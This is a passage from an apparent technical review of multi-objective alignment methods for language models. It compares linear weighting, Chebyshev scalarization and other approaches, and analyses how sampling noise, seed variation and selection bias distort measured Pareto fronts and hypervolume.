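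Bone Soup trains each model on a mixture of the rewards. In the example, one model has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the other has 0.6 and 0.4. Merging them equally gives an average reward of −2.601, almost the optimum. For other weights, the method solves for the merging coefficients that reproduce them. A user who wants only one reward gets coefficients of 3 and −2, so the ends of the front are extrapolations beyond the trained models.

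Specialists may not always be the best models for their own rewards, which can make chord-gap tests misleading. On a question-answering task, Xie, Zhang and colleagues found that training for factuality alone made KL rise quickly and triggered early stopping. Training on a mixture of rewards was more stable and ended with higher factuality, even though factuality had less weight. If the specialists score below the best attainable on their own rewards, the line between them is too low, and a compromise model can be above it without being on the front.

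Their experiments used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and Reddit summaries, and T5-large for question answering. The published results include hypervolumes, where higher is better, and plots of the fronts, but they don't list the average rewards, so a reader can't calculate chord gaps.

| Trade-off | Merged specialists | MOD | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
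| Helpfulness and humor | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and preference, on summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

Bone Soup scores highest in each row. MOD's advantage over merging almost disappears, and merging beats MOD on helpfulness and humor, a pair where Shi and colleagues found a clear win for MOD. The comparison between the two methods may therefore depend on the specialists used.

Part of Bone Soup's lead may come from a final step that moves the merged model 10% to 50% further from its starting point, which resembles lowering β. Xie, Zhang and colleagues show that this step improves the front for helpfulness and harmlessness, but a fair test would compare the methods at equal KL.

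Hypervolume also misleads when the fronts have different numbers of points. For completeness and relevance in question answering, merged specialists have a hypervolume of 0.82 and retrained models 0.61, but the merged front has 11 undominated points and the retrained one has 3. On a straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 0), measured from (0, 0), 3 evenly spaced points have a hypervolume of 25 and 11 have 45. Spacing alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the reported one. The plots are more informative, and they show Bone Soup close to retraining on all three pairs and ahead on two. Bone Soup also stayed ahead of merged specialists with three random seeds.

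### Guiding a frozen model

Other decoding methods leave the main model untouched and steer it with a smaller one. *GenARM* (2024) introduced the autoregressive reward model, a language model whose log-probability for each token serves as that token's reward. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, describe how it handles several rewards. GenARM trains one such model per reward and draws the next token with a probability proportional to

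base model's probability × (reward model 1's probability)^(w₁/β) × (reward model 2's probability)^(w₂/β).

PARM replaces the separate reward models with a single one that takes the weights as an input, as Panacea's policy does. It trains this model on a weighted sum of the losses for the individual qualities. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single reward model, but in it the weights rescale and shift features that all the qualities share. With either method, a 7-billion-parameter reward model can guide a 65-billion-parameter base model that would take a lot of compute to tune.

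Both papers tested helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B as the base model, 1,500 test prompts and 11 sets of weights. They report hypervolume and the mean inner product, which is the average weighted reward when each policy is scored with its own weights.

| Method | Hypervolume, PARM paper | Mean inner product, PARM paper | Hypervolume, UniARM paper | Mean inner product, UniARM paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
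| Merged specialists | 69.79 | 1.40 | 68.54 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 88.73 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | – | 129.16 | 3.58 |

The mean inner product is no better than hypervolume for judging convexity, and the two can rank methods differently. GenARM scores higher than MOD on hypervolume but lower on the mean inner product. This could happen if GenARM's policies are good but don't match the weights users asked for. Lin and colleagues report that GenARM's points cluster and leave gaps.

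The mean inner product also depends on each reward's arbitrary zero point. Lin and colleagues describe PARM's rise from GenARM's 0.80 to 2.59 as an increase of 223.8%, but adding 10 to every reward would shrink the increase to 17%. The score doesn't favor an even spread of policies either. Lin and colleagues credit PARM's high score partly to its evenly spread points, but on a straight front an even spread would lower the score. For example, on a straight front from (0, 10) to (10, 0), 11 evenly spaced policies score 7.0, while always serving the better of the two specialists for each preference scores 7.7.

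GenARM's mean inner product was 0.80 in the first paper and 1.78 in the second, which limited responses to 512 tokens instead of 1,024. This difference of 0.98 is larger than UniARM's lead of 0.83 over PARM, so settings unrelated to the trade-off can affect the score as much as the choice of method.

Xie, Ban and colleagues report helpfulness and harmlessness scores for some individual responses. They gave UniARM a question based on an offensive stereotype and varied the weight on helpfulness. At a weight of 0.4, the response scored 2.67 for helpfulness and −6.75 for harmlessness. Its harmlessness score is 8.9 below the line between the responses at 0.3 (1.10, 7.96) and 0.7 (6.50, −12.00). The front of average scores over 1,500 prompts could still be smooth and convex, because the model switches from answering to refusing at different weights for different prompts.

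## Direct comparisons of linear weights with other objectives

Most of the fronts described so far come from methods that aim to maximize a linearly weighted sum of rewards, and such methods may never produce a policy that lies in a dent. A more direct test is to train with an objective that can reach dents and see whether it finds useful policies that linear weights miss.

The usual alternative to linear weights is Chebyshev scalarization. It sets an ideal point that is at least as good as any policy on every reward, multiplies each reward's shortfall from that point by a weight, and minimizes the largest weighted shortfall. Every point on the front, including those in non-convex parts, is optimal under this objective for some set of weights.

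In the worked example with policies at (0, 10), (4, 4) and (10, 0), the ideal point is (10, 10). With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfalls are 5, 3 and 5, so Chebyshev scalarization picks (4, 4), which no linear weights select.

### Panacea with both objectives

Zhong and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They trained Panacea with DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, once with linear weights and once with the Chebyshev objective, using the same model, data and training method. They scored each version by pairwise accuracy at 11 sets of weights. In the table, sparsity is the mean squared distance between neighboring points on the front, so a lower value means a more even spread.

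| Starting model | Objective | Hypervolume | Mean weighted accuracy | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Linear | 0.322 | 0.639 | 0.30 |
| Llama 1 | Chebyshev | 0.317 | 0.637 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 | Linear | 0.337 | 0.653 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | Chebyshev | 0.334 | 0.652 | 0.53 |

Linear weights have the higher hypervolume on both models, by 1.6% and 0.9%. The published settings list one random seed and the scores have no error bars, so these differences could be due to chance. Switching from Llama 1 to Llama 2 changed the hypervolume by at least three times as much as switching the objective did.

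The uneven spread under the Chebyshev objective may come from how it interacts with DPO. The DPO objective can't rise above zero, so Zhong and colleagues use zero as the ideal value for both qualities. The shortfall is then the DPO loss, which starts at ln 2, about 0.69, for both qualities. Suppose the helpfulness specialist's helpfulness loss falls to 0.60 while its harmlessness loss rises to 0.75. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its weighted losses are 0.36 and 0.30. The helpfulness term is larger, and no policy can lower it further, so the specialist is already the best policy for those weights.

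If the harmlessness specialist mirrors these losses, the Chebyshev objective favors a compromise only when the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.44 and 0.56. Of the 11 weights that Zhong and colleagues tested, only equal weights fall in that range. Chebyshev training may therefore have done little to optimize the middle of the front, where a dent would matter most, so the near-tie is weaker evidence against a dent than it first appears.

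Zhong and colleagues also write down a Chebyshev objective for reinforcement learning, but they consider it less suitable because the maximum reward is hard to determine. Another drawback is that it takes the largest weighted shortfall for each response and then averages these shortfalls, instead of averaging the rewards first. If the three points in the worked example were single responses, the best policy under this objective would always give the response at (4, 4). A coin flip between the other two would average (5, 5), which is better on both rewards. The objective suits users who need every response to be balanced, but it can miss the front of average rewards altogether.

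### What a dent would look like

Fronts with a known shape show how large a difference to expect. Suppose a front runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0), training is exact with no KL penalty, and each objective is tried at 11 evenly spaced weights. The table gives the hypervolume measured from (0, 0).

| Shape of the front | Linear weights | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle bulging outward | 0.737 | 0.731 |
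| Straight line | 0 to 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Quarter circle bulging inward | 0 | 0.174 |

On the outward curve, linear weights are ahead by 0.8% and their points are more evenly spread, as in Panacea's scores. On the inward curve, linear weights reach only the two endpoints. The result for the straight line is a range because all its points tie at equal weights, so the eleventh run could end anywhere on it.

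A real failure would probably look less extreme, because Panacea's parameters change gradually with the weights, so it can produce intermediate policies even where exact training would jump from one end to the other. Zhong and colleagues also reported accuracies rather than the losses they trained on. Still, if the front had a deep dent, we would expect linear weights to leave a large hole in the middle, but they gave the more even spread.

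The problem with a non-convex front that Agnihotri and colleagues used to motivate MOPO is a useful control. For x = 0, the policy picks a number y between 0 and 1 and receives the rewards y² and −log(1 + y). Every weighted sum of these rewards is highest at y = 0 or y = 1, so trying more weights doesn't find any value in between. With a weight of 0.45 on the first reward, Chebyshev scalarization gives y ≈ 0.63, where the rewards are (0.40, −0.49).

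Even in this example, the front is non-convex only if the policy must choose a single value of y. Choosing y = 1 with probability 0.4 and y = 0 otherwise gives expected rewards of (0.40, −0.28), which is better than the Chebyshev solution. Linear weights also found no solutions in the middle of the front in Hu and colleagues' robot experiment.

### What a win over linear weights can prove

Several papers argue that linear weights can't reach dents in the front, then report that another method beats a linear baseline. That result doesn't establish that the front has a dent, and a large win can even be evidence against one.

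A method that reaches dents in the front can fill gaps between the policies found with linear weights, but it can't push the front beyond the lines that join those policies, because dents lie below the lines. If another method's policy lies above the lines, then for some linear weights it has a higher weighted sum of rewards than every policy in the linear sweep. Either the sweep skipped those weights or its training fell short of the maximum.

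For example, suppose a linear sweep that includes equal weights finds only (0, 10) and (10, 0). A rival policy at (4, 4) would be evidence of a dent. A rival at (6, 6) would be a much bigger improvement, but its equal-weight score is 6, compared with 5 for the linear policies, so the equal-weight run should have found it or something better. The same reasoning applies whenever a rival beats a linear policy on every reward, unless the rival has moved further from the reference policy. In that case, the KL penalty may have kept the linear run from reaching it.

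A sweep over linear weights never shows the points that linear weights can't reach, so researchers need to compare it with other methods. Those comparisons must look for a policy trained with another objective that no other policy dominates and that lies below the line between two linear policies.

Researchers could then add more linear weights around the gap. The new runs should fill the gap if the front curves outward there, but they should keep landing on either side of it if the front curves inward and the KL penalty is small. Repeating both sweeps with several seeds would show whether the position of the other objective's results is more than noise.

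### Papers that report gains

Four papers give enough detail to apply this test. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) selects training examples that match a user's preferred balance of rewards. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts rewards or their weights during training. *Beyond Compromise* presents Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), which sometimes accepts a change that would lower one reward but raise the others. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolves a population of models.

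| Method | Example of reported gain | Error bars | Other changes | Dent measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | Hypervolume of 0.753, against 0.378 for reinforcement learning with linear weights | None | Data, training method, compute and number of policies | Only in a constructed set of training data |
| Dynamic weighting | Answers of 650 tokens, against 831 to 861 with fixed weights, at about the same accuracy | None | Path of the weights during training | No |
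| PLC | Average judge score of 7.49, against 7.03 for another method | Spread over responses, not over training runs | Filter on training signals | No |
| EvoPref | Coverage of 82.5%, against 70.0% for the method ORPO | 30 runs, p < 0.001 | Search method and number of policies | No |

### Selecting data by direction

ParetoHqD treats the user's weights as a direction in the space of rewards. If both rewards run from 0 to 1, a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets the ray that starts at the ideal point (1, 1) and passes through (0.7, 0.3). Along this ray, the shortfalls from the ideal point are in a ratio of 3 to 7, so multiplying each by its weight makes them equal. With two rewards, Chebyshev scalarization is designed to produce the same balance on a continuous front, so ParetoHqD resembles Chebyshev scalarization applied to choosing data.

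For each set of weights, Gu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to imitate the 100 examples closest to the ray, chosen from among the best in the dataset. They then had some of the resulting models answer 10,000 more prompts, selected the best of these responses in the same way and trained on 50 of them. For helpfulness and harmlessness, this took 56 GPU-hours in total, compared with 2,273 for reinforcement learning with linear weights.

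The doubled hypervolume can't be attributed to the objective alone, because other things changed too. ParetoHqD's front had 11 policies and the reinforcement learning front had 5. On a straight front, that difference alone would raise the hypervolume from 0.375 to 0.45. Hypervolume also varied between methods that use linear weights. MODPO had 5 policies too and should in theory reach the same policies as reinforcement learning for the same β, but its hypervolume of 0.507 differed from reinforcement learning's by 0.13. That is more than ParetoHqD's lead of 0.12 over Rewards-in-Context, the next-best method.

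Many of the baseline policies also produced broken text. Gu and colleagues counted a response as collapsed if it had fewer than five words or repeated a short phrase more than three times. The collapse rate was 35% for reinforcement learning with linear weights and 7% for ParetoHqD. Their follow-up test indicates that using a small set of good examples accounted for nearly all of this difference, although they blame linear weights for teaching the model conflicting patterns. When they trained on only 100 examples, the collapse rate was 6.7% if the examples were chosen by weighted sum and 6.1% if they were chosen by direction.

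This follow-up is also the closest the paper comes to a fair test of linear weights, because both versions imitate the same number of examples and skip the second stage. Gu and colleagues describe the front of the original dataset as convex. Selecting by direction still gave a wider range of policies, so its advantage can't have come from reaching a non-convex part of the front. They give a more likely reason, which is that the 100 examples with the highest weighted sum are scattered along the front, and neighboring weights select many of the same ones.

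Gu and colleagues had to remove data to create a dent that linear weights would miss. In the reduced dataset, the weighted sum selected no examples from the dented region, and the trained models left part of the front uncovered. This is a useful demonstration of the failure, but the dent is in the rewards of individual training examples. A model that imitates examples from both sides of the dent can still have average rewards on the line between them.

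### Changing the weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They argue that fixed weights are inadequate because the rewards depend on the model's parameters in a non-linear and non-convex way. But such a relationship doesn't imply a non-convex front. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and its response earns rewards (1, 0) with probability σ(θ) and (0, 1) otherwise, where σ is the logistic function. Both expected rewards are S-shaped functions of θ, but they always sum to 1, so the front is a straight line.

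The first method keeps the user's weights fixed. After each training step, it checks whether the model has added hypervolume to the front found so far, and multiplies all the rewards in the next step by a factor between 0.5 and 2. This changes the strength of the training signal but not the balance between the rewards, so it doesn't offer a new way to reach dents in the front.

With GRPO, one of the three reinforcement learning algorithms Lu, Wang and colleagues used, the factor may have no effect. Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same question and divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change the result. Yet they report that this method and fixed weights differ under GRPO by up to 82 tokens in length and 0.018 in accuracy. If they used the standard version, these differences are a rough measure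 of how much results vary between identical runs.

The second method does change the weights. It gives more weight to rewards that would move the model's parameters in a direction similar to that of all the rewards combined, or that still have a strong training signal. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

Even so, the weighting is linear at every step, and the paper's convergence analysis requires the changes in the weights to shrink to zero. Once the weights have settled, a run that maximizes the weighted sum ends at a supported point, so the method could end in a dent in the front only if it stopped short of that maximum.

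The next table compares it with fixed weights of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 for each of the other rewards. Each cell gives accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the best checkpoints of a run. Lu, Wang and colleagues report separate fixed-weight baselines for their two methods. For the second method, they used a declining learning rate instead of a constant one and effectively turned off clipping, which limits the size of each update.

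| Algorithm | Fixed weights, first baseline | Fixed weights, second baseline | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 | 0.755 / 1,361 / 0.825 | 0.802 / 1,202 / 0.868 |
| RLOO | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 |

Changing weights clearly beat the second baseline on length and clarity. Both baselines used fixed weights, but the first did about as well as changing weights under GRPO. Under REINFORCE, its answers were about half as long and much clearer, though less accurate. Training settings therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between fixed and changing weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues ran the first REINFORCE baseline three times and reported the run that converged fastest, which gave it an advantage.

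They compared each method with only three sets of fixed weights, all of which gave every reward between 0.25 and 0.5. That range is too narrow to show that fixed weights can't reach a region. Under GRPO, the policy trained with changing weights is at least as good as all three policies in the second baseline on accuracy, length and clarity. A point in a dent in the front can't be better than its supported neighbors on every reward, so this result suggests that the fixed-weight runs had not reached the front.

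Lu, Wang and colleagues also report that their methods gain little when rewards conflict. On two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and changing the weights helped only slightly. If dents were the problem, the methods should help in these cases, because a dent requires a trade-off. On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, models trained only for accuracy stayed close to models trained only for clarity throughout training.

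### Relaxing conflicts between rewards

*Beyond Compromise* instead attributes the failure of linear weights to local optima. Training can get stuck at a poor optimum because every route to a better one first makes some reward worse. At each token, the paper's method, PLC, checks whether one reward's advantage is negative while the others' combined advantage is positive. If so, it reduces the weight on the negative advantage, by more when the combined advantage is larger.

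PLC is meant to reach a higher peak of the same weighted sum. In the paper's theory, the linear sum is the underlying objective, and the filter fades as training converges. If PLC works as intended, it finds policies that linear weights should have found, so its success would be evidence of incomplete training, not of a dent in the front.

The main comparison covers merged specialists, Rewards-in-Context and Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), but not reinforcement learning on a weighted reward. GAPO searches for updates that improve all the rewards together. Methods like GAPO can in principle stop inside a dent, since they need only reach a point where no small step improves every reward. A language model judge scored responses from the 8-billion-parameter models from 0 to 10. The average scores are below, and the chord gaps are calculated from them.

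| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Chord gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmless specialist | 3.57 | 8.71 | 6.13 | – |
| More helpful specialist | 5.79 | 8.47 | 7.13 | – |
| Merged specialists | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 | −0.33 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 | −0.06 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 | +0.33 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 | +0.80 |

PLC is well above the line between the specialists, and its harmlessness score is higher than either of theirs. Linear weights could easily select such a policy. GAPO is also above the line, but a user who values helpfulness and harmlessness equally would do slightly better with the more helpful specialist. Merged specialists fall below the line, but the more helpful specialist scores higher than them on both measures, so they aren't on the front and can't be evidence that it is non-convex.

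The paper gives PLC's average as 7.49 ± 2.53 and GAPO's as 7.03 ± 2.75. The ± values show the spread of individual scores, not the uncertainty of the averages. With 500 judged responses, the standard error of the difference between the two methods is about 0.12 on each quality. PLC's leads of 0.53 on helpfulness and 0.41 on harmlessness are several times larger than that, so they are unlikely to come from the choice of prompts. They could still come from random variation between training runs, because the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

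The closest test against linear weights is an ablation that removes PLC's filter, leaving something close to ordinary weighted training. Without the filter, rewards leveled off at lower values. A second experiment makes this result harder to interpret. It varies a temperature that controls how sharply the filter responds, and at high temperatures the filter has little effect. The humor and helpfulness rewards added up to 1.66 at a temperature of 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. If the filter were the main cause of the gains, weakening it shouldn't first raise the total and then lower it. Variation between training runs may be as large as the filter's effect.

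### Evolving many adapters

EvoPref replaces gradient training with evolutionary search. Guo and colleagues start with 32 low-rank adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct and score each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They keep the adapters that are undominated and far apart in their scores, then create new ones by making random changes and blending pairs. An archive divides the space of scores into 1,000 cells and stores at most one adapter in each. Because selection never uses a weighted sum, the population can in principle settle on a non-convex part of the front.

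The EvoPref paper claims that its method explores non-convex regions that linear interpolation can't reach. It contrasts EvoPref with rewarded soups, but merging models can miss good policies even when the front is convex, so that contrast wouldn't show that the front is non-convex.

The headline comparison doesn't test linear weights either, because ORPO and the other gradient baselines each train on one overall preference, without separate weights for the three qualities. Coverage also favors a method that returns a whole archive, since it measures how many distinct kinds of preference a set of policies satisfies. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, given the 30 runs and equal compute budgets. On RewardBench, a general test of preference quality, the median scores were much closer, at 75.5% for EvoPref and 75.0% for ORPO.

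Guo and colleagues also included baselines that come closer to testing linear weights. One is an evolutionary search that maximizes a weighted sum, but it uses only one set of weights (0.4, 0.3 and 0.3). Another, MOEA/D, spreads 32 sets of weights across the front and uses the Chebyshev objective for each. Rerunning MOEA/D with weighted sums would change only the objective, as in Panacea's comparison, and 30 runs of each version would show whether any difference was larger than expected by chance.

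## How sampling noise blurs the shape

Each point on a measured front is an average over a limited set of prompts, usually from a single training run, so every point would move if researchers repeated the measurement. Chord gaps calculated from published scores are often only a few hundredths or tenths of a point, and chance alone can produce gaps of that size.

### Where the noise comes from

A model's average score depends on which prompts researchers choose, since some are harder to answer helpfully or safely than others, and on which of many possible responses the model gives to each prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the variance of the average is the sum of the variance between prompts and the variance between responses to the same prompt, divided by the number of prompts. Sampling several responses per prompt reduces only the variance between responses.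 In one of Miller's examples, sampling two responses per prompt instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both parts of the noise for many pairs of models that answered the same questions. Sampling responses usually contributed the larger part. This is probably also true of neighboring policies on a front, because they tend to do poorly on the same prompts, so it is worth sampling several responses per prompt.

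Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, removes the variation between responses, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose. Lowering it changes the model's behavior and can make scores vary more from prompt to prompt.

Training also adds variation, because the random seed sets the order of the training data and the starting values of any new parameters. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained the same Greek reasoning model three times and changed only the seed. With greedy decoding, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

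How much results vary between seeds depends heavily on the method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) covers three models and five training procedures, each with eleven mixtures of training data and three seeds. For a score of political agreement, the typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. A researcher who borrows an error estimate from another method could be wrong by a factor of about six.

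Researchers also have to choose among checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model with three seeds. For one agent, the checkpoints with the best proxy scores beat the final checkpoints by an average of 1.4 to 3.2 points on each of five benchmarks. For the other agent, the two choices gave identical results. A difference like the first agent's could by itself bend the front if a sweep used the final checkpoint at some weights and the best one at others.

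*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) reports fixing all random seeds for consistency. This makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed. Training with several seeds, as Zhong and colleagues did with three for Panacea, gives at least a rough idea of that variation.

### The error of a chord gap

Suppose that M is a measured point between A and B, k is the slope of the line from A to B, and M lies a fraction t of the way along it. For each point, let u be the error in its second reward minus k times the error in its first. Small errors then change the chord gap by

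u(M) − (1 − t) × u(A) − t × u(B).

The errors in the first reward matter because a point that moves to the right ends up higher relative to a falling line. If all six coordinates have independent errors with the same standard error s, the standard error of the gap is

s × √((1 + k²) × (1 + t² + (1 − t)²)).

For a midpoint on a front of slope −1, this is √3 × s, or about 1.7s. For the next table, we assume one response per prompt and a standard deviation of 1.5 in scores across responses. For the last column, we also assume that all three policies answer the same prompts and that their scores correlate at 0.5 across prompts.

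| Prompts | Standard error of each average | Standard error of the gap, separate prompts | Standard error of the gap, shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.106 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 0.034 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 20,000 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With 200 separate prompts, a gap must be at least about 0.36 from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level. These figures don't include training variation or errors in the reward model, which more prompts would not remove.

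Testing every policy on the same prompts reduces the noise in the gap, because a prompt that lowers every policy's score equally lowers the point and the line together and leaves the gap unchanged. If the policies' scores have correlation ρ across prompts, the standard error at the midpoint is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Researchers can calculate the second reward minus k times the first for each policy on each prompt, combine the three values into a gap for that prompt, and find the standard error of the average gap. This extends Miller's paired standard error from two models to three.

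If prompts come in related groups, such as several turns of one conversation, the standard error calculation has to treat each group as a unit. Miller found that doing this on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, tripled the standard error of a model's score.

Conflict between the rewards can also reduce the error. If responses that score high on one reward tend to score low on the other, sampling noise moves a point mostly along the front instead of across it. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two errors, the midpoint's standard error falls from 1.7s to 1.2s.

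In Shi and colleagues' Helpful Assistant experiment, which used 2,000 test prompts, 19 of the 20 compromise policies were above the plane through the three specialists, the highest by 0.10. If the standard deviation per response is again 1.5, these formulas give a standard error of 0.05 to 0.06 for a point's height above the plane, ignoring any reduction from shared prompts. Even the highest point is therefore less than two standard errors above the plane. The 19 positive results are also not independent evidence of a bulge, because they all use the same three specialists, and an unluckily low score for one specialist lowers the plane under many of the compromises.

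Reducing the error from variation between training runs requires more runs, not more prompts. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting their largest difference between two training recipes, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe at the 5% level with 90% power. For a midpoint on a front of slope −1, the same calculation gives 32 seeds per point if the gap equals the standard deviation between seeds, and 8 if it is twice as large. In Agnihotri's two-reward tests, a typical standard deviation between runs is 0.04. At that value, a gap calculated from single runs has a standard error of 0.07, and averaging five runs per point reduces it to 0.03.

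### False dents

Suppose five policies lie exactly on a straight front, but the second reward is measured with small errors for the middle three.

| True point | Measured point | Gap from the line between its measured neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | (0, 4) | – |
| (1, 3) | (1, 3.2) | +0.30 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 1.8) | −0.35 |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1.1) | +0.20 |
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) | – |

The middle policy appears to be in a dent 0.35 deep, although no error is larger than 0.2. It happened to score too low while its neighbors scored too high, so all three errors add to the depth of the dent.

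Noisy sweeps normally produce false dents like this. On a straight front with independent, symmetric errors, each gap is about as likely to be negative as positive. A sweep with 11 weights contains three non-overlapping groups of three neighboring points, and the chance that all three groups have a positive gap is 1 in 8. So one or more false dents will appear at least about 87.5% of the time.

Adding more weights to the sweep makes it harder to judge the shape from neighboring measurements. Suppose the front is a parabola whose middle is 1 point above the line between its ends. With 11 evenly spaced measurements, each one between the ends is only 0.04 points above the line between its neighbors. The sampling error in this gap is about the same as in the 1-point gap, so measuring it with the same relative precision takes 625 times as many prompts. Comparing a measurement with the line between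 two distant ones is a better test of overall shape, though it can miss a narrow dent.

### False bulges

The same five measurements can also make the straight front appear to bulge. If a researcher drops the middle point and joins the others, the curve passes through (1, 3.2) and (3, 1.1), both above the true front, and its height midway between them is 2.15 instead of 2. Drawing the outer hull always hides dents in this way, and it keeps the points that errors pushed outward.

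*KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-objective Optimisation* (2021) explains that solutions surviving on a noisy front are typically there because of large favorable errors, so their scores overestimate their true quality. Scoring them again shows how good they really are.

The size of this bias depends on how many candidates compete. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the bias from picking the candidate with the highest measured score. That score overstates the candidate's true quality by (1 − h²) × σ × κ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates, about 0.56 for two candidates and 1.54 for ten. If all the candidates are equally good, h² is zero and the winner's lead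 is due entirely to noise.

On a front, this bias affects compromises more than specialists. Suppose a researcher saves ten equally good checkpoints at each weight, with independent errors, and keeps the one with the highest weighted score. The equal-weight winner is overstated by about 1.1s on both rewards. Each specialist is overstated by 1.5s on its own reward and not at all on the other. On a straight front of slope −1, the midpoint appears 0.64s above the line joining the specialists, or 0.07 with 200 prompts. If each specialist is a single checkpoint rather than the best of ten, the false bulge grows to 2.2s, or 0.23. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove it, because selection biases every run in the same direction.

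Some published plots use this kind of selection, including Zhou and colleagues' plots for MODPO. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025), on reinforcement learning outside language models, plots the best random seed for each algorithm. Someone who needs to deploy a policy can still reasonably choose the one that measured best. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimated value from regret, which is the loss from picking the wrong option. It predicts that uncorrected estimates should do well at keeping regret low. But a plot of the front uses the estimated values, which are biased.

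Noise also changes which policies appear to be on the front. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) compares ways of shortening a model's reasoning and plots trustworthiness against length. On HarmBench, a safety test, only 30.8% of 10,000 resamplings of the data gave exactly the original set of methods on the front. Two main members stayed on it in 91.2% and 99.8% of resamplings, while nearby points sometimes joined them. A dent in the front can depend on a point like these that barely avoids being dominated.

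### Noise in hypervolume

The false dent in the five-point example barely changes the hypervolume. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the hypervolume is 6 for the true points and 6.1 for the measured points.

Larger errors tend to raise hypervolume. Suppose only the middle point has an error, of 1.5 in its second reward. If the error is upward, the point moves to (2, 3.5) and the hypervolume rises from 6 to 8. If it is downward, the point moves to (2, 0.5), where (3, 1) dominates it, and the hypervolume falls only to 5. The average is 6.5, above the true value of 6, because the other points limit the loss from a downward error but not the gain from an upward one. In this example, the bias appears only once the error exceeds the distance to the neighboring points, so a dense front with many similar policies is more prone to this bias.

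Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, shows the same kind of bias in two other scores for fronts. One of them, R2, is the average result for users who each pick their favorite solution (lower is better). As the noise increased twentyfold, R2 improved from 12.7 to 7.1, although the solutions hadn't changed. In Branke's corrected version, users still choose by the noisy scores, but R2 is calculated from the true quality of what they choose. This version worsened slightly, from 13.0 to 13.4. Branke leaves a similar correction for hypervolume to future work.

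*Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) avoids the bias in artificial test problems by calculating hypervolume from the noiseless values. A language model's noiseless scores are unknown, so the nearest substitute is to score the selected policies again on a large set of new prompts.

Repeated runs show which differences in hypervolume are large enough to trust. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained one model for all weights and concentrated the training on the weights it served worst. They report means and standard deviations over five seeds. On harmlessness and helpfulness, their method's hypervolume was 10.59 ± 0.22, against 9.48 ± 0.11 for Bone Soup, a lead of about ten standard errors. On summary quality and faithfulness, their method also ranked first, with 1.478 ± 0.111 against 1.470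 ± 0.026, but its lead of 0.008 was less than a fifth of the standard error.

Lee and colleagues set the reference point slightly below the lowest score that any method got on each reward. One score that is low by chance can therefore enlarge every method's hypervolume, so hypervolumes from different comparisons aren't on the same scale. The standard deviations also don't give the error of a chord gap, because calculating that error requires the scores of individual points.

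### The same model with different scores

*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) allows a rare comparison of scores for the same model within one study. Erdogan traded helpfulness against verbosity in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, counting lower verbosity as better. Erdogan trained one parameter update for each quality on 6,000 pairs of responses, then added the two updates to the original model with adjustable coefficients.

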